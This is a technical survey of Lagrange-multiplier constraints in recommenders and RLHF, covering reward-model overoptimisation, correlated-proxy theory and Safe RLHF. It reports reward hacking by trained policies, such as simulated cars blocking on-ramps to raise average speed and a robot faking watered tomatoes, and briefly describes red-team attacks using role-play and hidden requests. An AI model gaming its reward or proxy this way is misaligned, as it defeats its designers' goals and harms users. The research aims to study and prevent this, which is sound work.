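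The right penalty weight may not exist, as in the earlier problem of minimising cos x under a limit on sin x. Suppose training can produce only three models. A has a loss of 0 and harm of 10, B has a loss of 6 and harm of 5, and C has a loss of 10 and no harm. If harm may not exceed 5, B is the best single model. With a penalty weight of c, the totals of loss and weighted harm are 10c for A, 6 + 5c for B and 10 for C. B beats A only if c is above 1.2, and beats C only if c is below 0.8, so no weight selects B. On a graph of loss against harm, B lies above the straight line from A to C, and no fixed weight can select a point above such a line.

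An adaptive multiplier would hover around 1 while training switched between A and C, much as it does in the cos x problem. An equal mixture of A and C has an average loss and harm of 5 each. That average is better than B, but half the draws have a harm of 10. Ramirez and colleagues reached the right answer to the cos x problem at every limit they tried, but only after adding strong damping with PI control.

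The main test was about tuning. A simple classifier had to separate 400 points, half from each class, while giving one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. The test used the same 20 numbers, from 0 to 100, first as fixed penalty weights and then as step sizes for the multiplier. No penalty weight came within one percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average between 50% and 54%, and the others pushed it to 75% or more. The multiplier hit the target with all but the five smallest step sizes, which were too slow. Accuracy was 84% when the multiplier hit the target, compared with 74% for the penalty weight that came nearest to it.

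The multiplier settled at 1.83, but the sweep of fixed penalty weights went from 1 straight to 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer sweep might well have found a weight that works. The test therefore shows that the step size is much easier to choose than the penalty weight, but it does not show that every fixed weight fails on this task.

The test also constrains an average probability rather than a count of decisions. With classes of equal size and 84.25% accuracy, the classifier can assign at most 65.75% of the points to the favoured class, even if every mistake goes that way. It satisfies the constraint on probabilities but would violate a rate constraint requiring 70% of decisions to favour that class.

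Speed is not much of an objection to multipliers, which added about 5% to training time in this task and under 2% in a larger one. Other objections carry more weight:

- Some quantities have no natural threshold, and for those a penalty may describe the designers' wishes better than a limit.
- Moderate tuning of a fixed penalty is often good enough, and it needs no new machinery.
- Small batches of data give noisy readings of the constraint, and damping the multiplier adds settings of its own.
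- A model that complies on its training data may not comply on new data.

Ramirez and colleagues reply that fixed penalties are subject to the same noise and generalise no better. They accept the first objection, and say that penalties suit proxy quantities without a clear threshold. Likes and shares on a video platform are arguably such quantities.

### From clicks to several objectives

A web portal that maximises clicks can neglect what happens afterwards, such as whether people read the page. In *Click shaping to optimize multiple objectives*, Agarwal, Chen and colleagues (2011) took several objectives into account when choosing links. In *Personalized click shaping through lagrangian duality for online recommendation* (2012), the same team used Lagrange multipliers to tailor that choice to each user.

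Multipliers suit a busy website because most of the computation can be done in advance. Basu, Saha and Chatterjee (2016) describe solving for the multipliers offline and using them to make recommendations online. Suppose one link has a 10% chance of a click and an expected reading time of 5 seconds, and another has 8% and 9 seconds. If the score is the click probability plus λ times the reading time, the second link ranks higher once λ exceeds 0.005. The server can rank links for each visitor using one stored multiplier per constraint.

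### A live trial on short videos

*Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial with live users at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. The main metric was total watch time. The formal problem sets a minimum for each of the other user responses, such as likes, shares and comments.

Responses such as likes are rare, and a single critic that predicts the sum of these responses and watch time can fail to capture them. In a public dataset of 68 million video views, users liked 1.6% of videos and pressed the "hate" button on 0.05%. Cai and colleagues used these logs to estimate how different policies would perform. Compared with a model that imitated the existing recommendations, a Lagrangian method with a single critic raised watch time by 1.7% but also raised "hate" responses by 28%. Using a separate critic for each response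 raised watch time by 1.1% and reduced "hate" responses by 8%.

Cai and colleagues' own method first trains a policy to maximise interactions alone. It then trains a second policy to maximise watch time while staying close to the first. The second policy has the same form as one trained with a KL penalty that uses the interaction policy as the reference. They call the weight on closeness a Lagrange multiplier, but in practice it is a fixed penalty that they choose in advance. They use the same value for every constraint because searching over separate values would take too long.

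The live test divided users at random into groups, one of which kept the platform's default ranking model. The other models trained for a couple of days, then stayed fixed during a test lasting up to one day. The table gives changes relative to the default.

| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch time plus weighted interactions | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
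| Interactions only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Two-stage method | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

Cai and colleagues consider changes of 0.1% in watch time and 1% in interactions statistically significant on this platform. By that standard, the two-stage method significantly increased watch time, shares and downloads, and its fall in comments was not significant. The company then fully deployed the method. The trial is good evidence for the two-stage design but not for adaptive multipliers, because the method's weight did not respond to violations.

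The fall in comments also shows that a combined measure can hide a loss. The interaction reward recorded only whether a user shared, downloaded or commented, so extra shares could make up for missing comments. A separate limit on each type of response would have prevented this substitution, at least among the types that were given limits.

Random assignment supports the claim that the method increased sharing, but not that it left users better off. Cai and colleagues state that likes, follows and shares reflect satisfaction, but the trial did not check this against other evidence, such as users' own later judgements. People share videos that anger them as well as videos they enjoy, and both count equally. If a policy kept shares up by recommending more infuriating videos, a multiplier on shares would stay at zero while the harm grew. A one-day test is also too short to detect slow effects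 such as regret or lost sleep.

### Newer deployments

Recent systems use constraints to hold secondary metrics steady while engineers change everything else. *ACT* (2025) describes an automated method for doing this at YouTube. Without it, engineers would have to retune the weights for every experiment, because adding a feature to a model can push an apparently unrelated metric below its required level. Holding the secondary metrics steady also makes experiments easier to interpret, because a gain in the main objective may otherwise come from a shift in those metrics.

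*LWGR* (2026) trains a recommender with the standard multiplier update in place of a hand-tuned weight. Its constraint helps keep the new model from doing worse than a reference model on the measured quantity, but any fault the reference model already has becomes part of the standard.

*From Prediction to Incrementality* (2026) describes LinkedIn's system for targeting marketing messages, which estimates how much a message would change a person's behaviour, not just how likely that person is to respond. This removes one common error in the proxy, counting actions people would have taken anyway. A solver then allocates messages under overall limits, starting from the previous period's multipliers. If it fails to converge, the system reuses those multipliers, which achieve over 99% of the best attainable value when conditions are stable. An eight-week live trial compared the whole system with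 the existing one, so it cannot isolate the effect of the multipliers.

Other companies use no multiplier and instead test each change against limits. *AgentX* (2026), a system in which AI agents propose and test changes to a recommender, blocks a change that severely damages a protected metric and refers the change to a person if the damage is moderate. *AutoLR* (2026) combines click and watch-time measures into one score and promotes a change only if no protected metric falls by more than a set allowance. It measures each fall against the current version of the system, so small losses can add up. With an allowance of 0.1 points, twenty successive changes could each pass and together lower a protected metric by 2 points. A multiplier tied to a fixed limit would start to rise as soon as the metric crossed that limit.

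## Experiments that withhold a known true reward from training

The Kuaishou trial counted shares and comments, but it could not show whether those counts tracked what was good for users. Experimenters can test whether a proxy tracks the true reward if they choose the true reward themselves and withhold it from training. They optimise only the proxy, score the outputs on the hidden *gold reward*, and check whether the two improve together. The gold reward is usually a formula or a large learned model, because collecting human ratings throughout training would be slow and expensive.

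*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an influential early example for language models, used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters. According to a later account in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023), raising the proxy score beyond a certain point began to lower the gold score, an effect called overoptimisation. Moskovitz and colleagues then tested whether Lagrange multipliers could hold training at the point where overoptimisation begins.

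### Finding where a proxy stops helping

They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. The model reads a few lines and writes the next one. Two component rewards compare its line with the one in the transcript. METEOR compares words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent reward is 1 if a classifier puts both lines in the same category, such as a question or a piece of information, and 0 otherwise.

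The gold reward combines six other text metrics. Three measure how closely the wording matches the transcript, and three measure the variety and length of the output. Moskovitz and colleagues say they picked these metrics because the combined score eventually falls as either component reward rises, not because it models human preferences. The experiment can therefore test a remedy for overoptimisation, but it provides no evidence of how common overoptimisation is.

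To find the limits, they first trained the model on each component reward alone, without a KL penalty. The gold score rose and then fell both times. They call the proxy's value when the gold score peaked the *proxy point*.

The best limit for one reward can depend on the other, because training on one also changes the other. Suppose the gold score is −(a − 2)² − (b − 2)², where a and b are the two component rewards, so the best point is a = 2 and b = 2. If training on a alone also raises b by half as much, the gold score peaks at a = 2.4, because going past 2 on a brings b closer to 2. Training on b alone would likewise give a limit of 2.4. But if a constrained method held both rewards at 2.4, both would be too high.

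Moskovitz and colleagues therefore fitted a surface to the gold scores from all these runs and used its highest point to set the two limits jointly. These limits differed from the two separate proxy points. The main experiments used limits of 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR.

### Four ways to use the limits

Moskovitz and colleagues compared four methods that use the limits, all built on PPO.

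| Method | Objective | Requirement on each component reward | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-SAT | bring both rewards close to their limits | none, but distance from the limit costs reward | fixed |
| μ-PPO | stay close to the reference policy | at least the limit | learned |
| All-PPO | maximise the combined reward | at most the limit | learned |
| ξ-PPO | stay close to the reference policy | exactly the limit | learned |

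μ-PPO and ξ-PPO reverse the usual arrangement. Closeness to the reference policy, normally a penalty, becomes the objective, and the component rewards become constraints. In μ-PPO, a multiplier falls once its reward reaches the limit, but the reward may keep rising as a side effect of training on the other one. ξ-PPO prevents this by letting multipliers go negative, so that a reward above its limit counts against the policy.

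To keep training stable, Moskovitz and colleagues restrict each multiplier to a fixed range, from 0 to 1 in μ-PPO and from −1 to 1 in ξ-PPO. The KL term, which keeps the policy close to the reference policy, then has a weight of 2 minus the sum of the two multipliers. If the limits are too high to reach, both multipliers rise towards 1 and this weight falls towards 0, which removes the protection the KL term would otherwise give.

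They also updated the multipliers using the rewards the model had actually earned. Early in training, the critic's estimates were inaccurate enough to make the policy appear to meet a limit when it did not, or the reverse.

### Results

The best methods were μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end of training. The scores, plotted as averages over five random seeds, run from roughly 0.58 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. All three methods with learned multipliers approximately met their constraints, although intent kept rising past its limit under μ-PPO. All-PPO did worse, probably because its objective pushes the rewards up while its constraints push them down. In one run, its multipliers and rewards swung widely throughout, and averaging over several runs can hide such swings.

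The comparison was reasonably fair to the fixed-weight methods. PPO and PPO-SAT each had ten runs to tune their weights, the same number used to find the limits. Even ordinary PPO had one adaptive multiplier, on its KL divergence. When training lasted three times as long as planned, ξ-PPO's score was more stable than PPO's.

Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that adapting the weights helps in itself, since even the correct multipliers may not produce the right policy if they stay fixed throughout training. That explanation fits μ-PPO and ξ-PPO poorly, because the KL term in the objective favours one policy among those that would otherwise score equally. It seems more likely that adjusting the multipliers led to good weights that the search over fixed weights had missed.

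The choice of limits also mattered. With limits 10% lower, ξ-PPO improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower score. With limits 10% higher, it went past the range where the proxies were useful and did worse. The joint limits worked better than the two separate proxy points.

A better gold score did not necessarily mean a better conversation. In one sample, a speaker says that New York University has rejected them. The reply in the transcript is sympathetic, while the model trained with ξ-PPO generates "What did you do?"

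### The limits need the true reward

The multipliers here respond only to the component rewards, not to the gold score. The limits contain all the information about where the proxy goes wrong, and Moskovitz and colleagues could set them only by querying the gold score during earlier runs. They acknowledge that every method they tested needs some access to the true objective. In practice, designers might occasionally pause training to ask human raters.

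They also tried to find the limits within a single run, using a standard search algorithm called Nelder–Mead. It keeps three candidate pairs of limits, discards the worst and usually tries a new pair on the opposite side of the other two. ξ-PPO trains the policy until it reaches the new limits, and the gold score then measures how good they are. If the policy doesn't reach them within an eighth of the training budget, the gold score is measured at whatever point it has reached.

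This single-run version achieved strong scores in 256,000 training steps, while ten preliminary runs and a final one would take about 1.4 million. But the range of achievable limits was small, so the three starting pairs had a fair chance of including a good one. Some searches also settled on a pair that was only locally best, and the method still relies on the gold score.

### A second test with learned reward models

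Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested the constrained method on larger models while evaluating their own alternative. Their gold reward model, built on Llama 3, had eight billion parameters. They trained it on 57,000 pairs of responses, then used it to relabel 30,000 examples for training the proxies. The three proxies had 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and the policy, Alpaca-7B, had seven billion.

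The constraint kept the proxy reward near its limit, but the gold reward continued to change. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy's value alone may not be enough to show when overoptimisation begins. They also found the method unstable, as the average length of its responses varied more unpredictably than under any other method they tried.

One proxy score can correspond to many levels of true quality. Suppose the proxy adds a response's quality to its amount of padding. A response with quality 5 and no padding scores 5, and so does one with quality 3 and padding 2. If the limit is 5, the measured violation is zero in both cases. The limit also depends on the training runs used to find it. Those runs had no KL penalty, and the constrained policy may reach the same proxy score through different responses.

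This test differed from the original in several ways. Dai and colleagues used ξ-PPO with only one reward model, so the multiplier did not have to balance competing rewards, a main purpose of the method. Their reward came from a neural network rather than a formula like METEOR. They also replaced tanh, the smooth function that bounds the multipliers, with a cut-off at −1 and 1. With the few updates their large batches allowed, tanh kept the multipliers high for too long after the policy had met the constraint.

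With one reward, the ideal ξ-PPO policy is also the ideal policy for ordinary training with some fixed KL penalty, because both reweight the reference policy by the same exponential formula. Once training reached that policy, neither the proxy nor the gold reward would change, so if the gold reward keeps moving while the proxy stays at its limit, the policy has not settled. Some of the failure may therefore come from the primal-dual dynamics, which stronger damping might improve. Even a settled policy could still score poorly on the gold reward if the proxy limit was wrong.

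The new test counts against the broad claim that holding a proxy at a well-chosen limit also preserves the true reward. It does not refute the improvement that Moskovitz and colleagues found with two simple rewards. Dai and colleagues were testing a rival method as a baseline, and they report its training results only as curves.

### Keeping the policy where the reward model is reliable

Dai and colleagues blame overoptimisation mainly on responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. To identify such responses, they train the reward model both to score responses and to predict the next token in that data. A token counts as unsupported if its predicted probability is below a small threshold (1 in 10,000 in the main experiments).

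The researchers then compared responses produced during training with the starting model's responses. In one run, the proxy and the gold model agreed on which response was better in 75.9% of pairs when the new response contained only supported tokens. When it contained an unsupported token, agreement fell to 58.1%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Two other runs showed a similar drop.

Their method, *behaviour-supported policy optimisation*, gives every unsupported token a value lower than any real response could earn and leaves the targets for supported tokens unchanged. In effect, the policy can use the proxy freely where it has relevant data, but gains nothing by leaving that region. Both the proxy reward and the gold reward rose throughout training at all three proxy sizes, and this method reached the highest gold reward.

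In a further experiment, GPT-4o replaced the gold model as the judge of responses. After 158 steps, the model trained with ordinary PPO beat the starting model in 47% of comparisons, while the behaviour-supported one beat it in 62%. This experiment did not include the constrained method.

The approach addresses only errors caused by unfamiliar responses. If the reward model learned the wrong preference from its training data, every token of a bad response may be supported. Dai and colleagues also point out that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported response at all.

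### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) develop a similar idea into a general theory in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a reference policy, such as typical human driving, and call a proxy *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions that policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

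This definition excludes a proxy that was never aligned with the goal, such as the true reward multiplied by −1. It also allows the proxy and the true reward to disagree by any amount in situations the reference policy never reaches. But it is lenient, because a policy whose true reward doubles and then falls almost to its starting value is overoptimised but does not count as reward hacking.

One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true reward favours short journeys, and the proxy, average speed, correlates with it under ordinary driving. When training maximised average speed, the automated cars learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved faster but cars on the ramps never arrived.

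### How far the policy can move

The main theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues gives a minimum change in true reward. It measures each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²).

Here χ² is the *chi-squared divergence* between the two policies' visit frequencies. It equals the ratio of the new policy's frequency to the reference policy's for each state and action, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1. The theorem applies only if the new policy never does anything the reference policy never does.

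For example, suppose a reference policy chooses equally among four responses. The first two have a proxy score of 1 and the other two −1, and the proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.6. A policy that chooses equally between the first two responses gives each of them twice as often as the reference policy, so χ² is 1. Its proxy gain is 1, and the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.33. A policy that always gives the first response has the same proxy gain, but its χ² is 3 and the bound falls to −0.64. The correlation could come entirely from the second response, which this policy never uses.

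The theorem suggests maximising the proxy minus a penalty on √χ². The penalty's weight is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so a weaker correlation r requires a larger penalty. This weight is fixed, not a Lagrange multiplier. Laidlaw and colleagues also object that constraints only move the alignment problem, but their method needs a suitable reference policy and a value for r.

### Why similar actions can lead to different outcomes

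The KL penalty in language-model training compares the probabilities of actions in each state, but it doesn't account for how often the policy reaches that state. Over many steps, small changes in action can lead to states the reference policy rarely visits. Suppose a reference policy moves left or right with equal probability, and a new policy moves right 55% of the time. The KL divergence is only about 0.005 per step, but after 1,000 steps the new policy is on average 100 places to the right, more than three standard deviations from the reference policy's average position. The correlation provides little information about rewards there.

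Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost any penalty on action probabilities alone has this weakness. No value of such a penalty, however small, guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward. Their example is a simulator of diabetes treatment, where the proxy rewards cheaper care. A policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy takes similar actions but leaves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visit frequencies reflects the change in glucose.

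The distinction disappears when a chatbot writes one reply and the episode ends, because no later state depends on the reply. The choice between KL and chi-squared divergence still matters, because chi-squared penalises very unusual outputs much more heavily. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed error, a policy with errors above 1,000 in 1% of its outputs had a KL divergence of about 0.15, but its chi-squared divergence would be about 100,000.

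### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties on traffic, glucose control, pandemic policy, a chatbot and a small grid world. In the grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but can also earn proxy reward by standing where all the tomatoes appear watered. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

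| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy only | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

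Optimising the proxy alone did worse than the reference policy in every environment. The chi-squared penalty on visits did better than the KL penalty on actions in all five environments, but by very different amounts. In the glucose environment, it recovered most of the gain available from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator it recovered little, and for the chatbot its advantage over KL was smaller than the variation between seeds.

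These results use the best weight for each kind of penalty, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward. Designers who lack the true reward would have to choose a weight some other way. This is less of a problem for penalties on visits and penalties based on chi-squared divergence, because they did well across a wider range of weights.

Visit frequencies are also hard to calculate directly, so the method estimates the ratio from the output of a second network, a *discriminator*, trained to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. The penalty therefore relies on a learned critic, although this critic measures how unfamiliar the behaviour is, not how harmful.

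### Training against the worst plausible reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses the same definition of a proxy but treats the true reward as chosen by an opponent. The opponent may pick any reward that has the stated correlation with the proxy and a fixed average and standard deviation under the reference policy. The policy then maximises its worst-case reward.

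Liu and colleagues find the opponent's best choice with three Lagrange multipliers, one for each condition. If the proxy and the true reward both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the worst reward for a state and action is

(visit ratio − λ₁ × proxy − λ₂) ÷ (2λ₃).

The multiplier λ₁ enforces the correlation, λ₂ the average and λ₃ the variance. Since λ₃ is negative, the opponent assigns low rewards to whatever the policy does much more often than the reference policy does.

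If the policy always gives the first response in the example with four responses and a correlation of 0.6, the multipliers are about 2.06, 1 and −0.88. The opponent assigns a reward of −0.53 to the first response, 1.73 to the second and −0.6 to each of the other two. These rewards satisfy all three conditions because, across the four responses, they have an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with the proxy. The policy gains 1 on the proxy but loses 0.53 under these rewards.

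These multipliers constrain the opponent's reward rather than the policy, as those in earlier sections did. In the general version of the method, they also come from a formula instead of rising and falling during training. They depend on the correlation the designers state and do not respond to actual harm.

Putting the worst reward back into the policy's objective gives a guaranteed gain of

r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²).

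For the policy that alternates between the first two responses, the new bound is 0.6, compared with 0.33 from the earlier theorem. The new bound is exact because some permitted reward reaches it. But the two bounds are positive in the same cases, so the new one does not certify any additional policy as an improvement. It does give a better estimate of how much each policy could gain or lose, which can change which policy training favours.

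Liu and colleagues also describe a version in which the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as journey time and acceleration. This prevents the opponent from choosing implausible rewards. The weights it chooses help designers see which features a policy is most likely to sacrifice.

### Results of the worst-case method

Liu and colleagues used the same five kinds of environment. The general version had the best worst-case reward, but this is weak evidence on its own because the method trains for it. The true reward is a more independent check, and on that measure they claim only that the general version was competitive with the earlier method.

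The version with known features did best when the worst-case reward used those features. It lost much of its advantage when the evaluation used features of the true reward that were missing from training, while the general version hardly declined. Knowing the features therefore helps only if the list of features is right, and a designer who forgot a feature when writing the proxy could easily leave it out of the list too.

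The earlier method was weak partly because its critic, a discriminator, received too few updates. It therefore underestimated how unusual some behaviour was, and the policy still visited situations that the reference policy rarely or never reached. Training the discriminator more thoroughly reduced these visits and improved the worst-case reward without changing the objective.

The true reward could be arbitrarily bad in situations the reference policy never reaches, because the correlation doesn't constrain it there. Liu and colleagues exclude runs that enter such situations from their worst-case scores, and report separately how often policies visit them. They detected no such visits in the pandemic and glucose simulators, but acknowledge that the discriminator may have missed some.

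### If the assumed correlation is wrong

The guarantee depends on the correlation r, which designers may know only roughly. At an assumed correlation of 0.9, the policy that always gives the first response has a guaranteed gain of 0.28. If the real correlation is 0.6, the same policy could lose 0.53. Its guaranteed gain is positive only when the correlation is above about 0.82.

Guessing too low a correlation, r, is safer than guessing too high. For any policy that improves the proxy, the guaranteed gain rises with r, so a bound calculated for a correlation of 0.6 still holds if the real value is 0.9. But a lower guess also increases the penalty's weight relative to the proxy, which is √(1 − r²)/r, or about 0.5 at a correlation of 0.9 and 3.2 at 0.3. A policy trained at the lower value may therefore give up improvements that were safe to make.

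Liu and colleagues tested the effect of assuming the wrong correlation in the traffic and pandemic simulators. They kept each trained policy fixed and drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations. The general worst-case method had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. The version with known features was best only around 0.3 in traffic and from 0.7 to 0.9 in the pandemic simulator. As the correlation fell, the average rewards drew closer and all the methods' results became less predictable.

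These results suggest that a moderate error in r need not ruin the policy's average performance. They do not restore the guarantee, because a policy can perform well on average over 1,000 rewards and still perform badly on the real one.

For training, Liu and colleagues tried several values of r and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case reward. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. This procedure does not measure the real correlation. Designers could estimate that before optimisation starts by having people score a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. But a sample of ordinary driving would contain almost no cars parked across an on-ramp, so it would show little about how badly the proxy misjudges them.

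## Language models trained under a learned harm constraint

Designers can collect a new sample once the policy has changed, rather than relying only on one taken before optimisation. In *Safe RLHF*, a team at Peking University did this while training a chatbot in three rounds to be more helpful within a limit on harm. Before each round, people judged the current model's responses, and the team used those judgements to train a new cost model. The target metric here is harm as people would judge it.

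### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

If people give one overall preference between two responses, they have to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves. For example, when the question is about becoming a serial killer, one response might be a refusal, which is safer, and the other a complete, well-organised answer, which follows the instruction better.

The team therefore asked workers for separate judgements. They first marked each response as safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. The workers then ranked the responses to each prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

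Workers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. Training on the single preference made the model more helpful but reduced harm much less. Even with separate questions, about a third of the safety judgements conflicted, so the target metric is uncertain.

### A cost score with a fixed zero

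Because comparisons cannot reveal a constant offset, the cost model in *Safe RLHF* also learns from the safe and unsafe labels. Its loss for each pair of responses is

−log σ(cost of the more harmful − cost of the less harmful) − the sum over both responses of log σ(s × cost),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term rewards the right ranking. The label terms push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it.

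Suppose an unsafe response scores +2 and a safe one −1. The ranking term is 0.05 and the label terms add up to 0.44. Adding 3 to both scores leaves the ranking term unchanged but raises the label terms to 2.13, because the safe response now scores +2, on the unsafe side of zero.

On test data, the cost models for the three rounds ranked 74% to 76% of pairs correctly. They put 96% of responses on the correct side of zero in the first round, but only 85% and 86% in the next two. Because the later models misclassify about one response in seven, their scores alone are not enough to confirm that harm has fallen to a few per cent.

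### How the multiplier moves

The multiplier responds to a moving average of the cost model's scores. Its update rule is

new λ = λ × exp(step size × λ × measured violation),

which is the usual gradient step applied to the logarithm of λ. This keeps λ positive without a floor, but it makes a small multiplier slow to recover. With the step size of 0.04 used in the second and third rounds and a constant violation of 1, λ takes 13 updates to go from 1 to 2 and about 225 to go from 0.1 to 1. The plain rule would go from 0 to 1 in 25. After a long period of slack, this version could therefore react late to new harm.

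Like Stooke and colleagues, the team divides the combined objective by 1 + λ. It also splits the KL penalty equally between the reward and the cost, so that the division doesn't shrink the penalty. At λ = 3, the reward has a quarter of its original weight, while the KL penalty is unchanged. A high multiplier therefore also makes the KL penalty larger relative to the reward, which keeps the model closer to the reference policy.

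The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. The team plotted the multiplier and the average cost during the first round and reports that the multiplier was smaller when the model met the limit. The smaller multiplier prevented training from reducing measured harm further at the expense of helpfulness.

### Three rounds of training

The team started from Alpaca-7B, which gave harmful responses to about half of the evaluation prompts. In each round, the current model wrote three to six responses per prompt, workers labelled them, and the team trained new reward and cost models. The team then used reinforcement learning to train the next version of the model, with the previous version as the reference policy.

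Before the second and third rounds, researchers also attacked the current model (*red-teaming*) and added the successful prompts to the training set. In some attacks, they asked the model to play a role or list the advantages of something harmful. In others, they hid the request among formatting instructions. In one case, the first-round model refused to name the ideal murder weapon but then discussed the options.

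Fresh labels and attacks help keep the cost model accurate on the outputs the policy now produces. But the team did not compare this procedure with three rounds under a frozen cost model, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from the updates.

Workers labelled 53.1% of Alpaca-7B's responses as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Workers and GPT-4 also compared the models' responses in pairs, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings.

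| Judge | Gain in helpfulness | Gain in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 364 | 238 |
| GPT-4 | 245 | 268 |

On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 238 points means winning about 80% of comparisons.

Both judges were separate from the cost model used in training, so the improvement is not just a product of that model's errors. But they were not fully independent of it, because the evaluation used the same 14 categories as the training labels, and GPT-4's instructions listed them. The cost model and both judges could therefore miss a harm outside those categories. GPT-4's instructions for rating harmlessness also called for more helpful information once a response was safe, so that rating partly measures helpfulness.

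The team's own charts of reward and cost are weaker evidence because their scores come from a "unified" cost model, trained on data from all three rounds, that is closely related to the cost models used in training.

### The comparison with fixed weights

The team also trained models with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' responses with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness too strongly, and weights of 5 or more favoured harmlessness too strongly. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the model with the adaptive multiplier did better.

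The result supports using the multiplier to find a good weight, but it does not show that changing the weight during training is better in itself. Because of the KL penalty, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier should lead to the same policy if the other terms are unchanged. The best weight may have been between two of the seven weights tested.

The relative weight of the other terms may also have differed. The formula for the fixed-weight models is reward minus weighted cost, without the adaptive version's division by 1 + λ. At a weight of 100, the KL penalty would then be very small relative to the cost term, whereas the adaptive version keeps the two in proportion.

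### Every response, or the average response

The team wanted every response to every prompt to have a cost of zero or less. Because this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they trained the model to keep its average cost within a limit instead. Harmless responses can then offset harmful ones, as these sets of 100 responses show.

| Harmless responses | Harmful responses | Average cost |
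|---|---|---|
| 90 at −1 | 10 at +9 | 0 |
| 90 at −4 | 10 at +6 | −3 |
| 50 at −13 | 50 at +7 | −3 |

The first set meets a limit of 0 even though one response in ten is harmful. Lowering the limit to −3 may not help, because the harmless responses may also score lower. In the third set, half the responses are harmful. The cost score has no lower bound, so limiting the average alone does not cap the share of harmful responses. In the second and third rounds, the team added a small penalty on large scores when training the cost models, which makes such cases less likely.

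The mix of prompts also affects how strict the limit is. If 80% of prompts are ordinary requests with an average cost of −5, the average cost on the other 20% can be as high as +20 under a limit of 0. The team changed the mix of ordinary, dangerous and red-team prompts from round to round, so the same limit was not always equally strict for dangerous prompts.

A score that cannot go below zero gives more protection. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the average may not exceed 0.01, at most 2% of responses can score 0.5 or more. Designers could also directly limit the share of responses that score above zero, using a constraint like the rate constraints that Cotter and colleagues used for classifiers.

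### Ways to stop harmless responses offsetting harmful ones

One remedy is to ignore slack on each response before taking the average. The penalty is then based on

average of max(0, cost − limit)

instead of max(0, average cost − limit). With a limit of 0, the 90 harmless responses in the first set now contribute nothing and the ten harmful ones contribute 9 each. The new measure is 0.9, while the old one is 0.

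*Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses this per-response form to choose between finished responses, but not to train the model. It argues that enforcing safety on every sample would require a worst-case constraint, which makes optimisation brittle. This overstates the difficulty of using the formula above, which is still an average and can be estimated from ordinary samples. Using a multiplier creates a different problem, because if the new measure has to be zero, the violation is never negative and the multiplier can rise but never fall.

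To test the selection rule, the researchers generated ten responses to each of 80 prompts and picked the one with the highest reward after the penalty. A human expert judged 76 of the 80 selected responses safe when they came from the researchers' own model, and 49 when they came from a Safe RLHF model. The expert's judgement was separate from the scores used for selection, but the test compared two models, so it does not isolate the effect of the per-response penalty.

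Other methods change what the constraint measures. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes two of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* replaces the limit on expected cost with a guarantee that holds with high probability. The first set in the table shows why such a guarantee is useful. Its costs have a standard deviation of 3, so an average over 100 responses has a standard error of 0.3. To be 95% confident that the true average is at most 0, designers would need a measured average of about −0.5 or lower.

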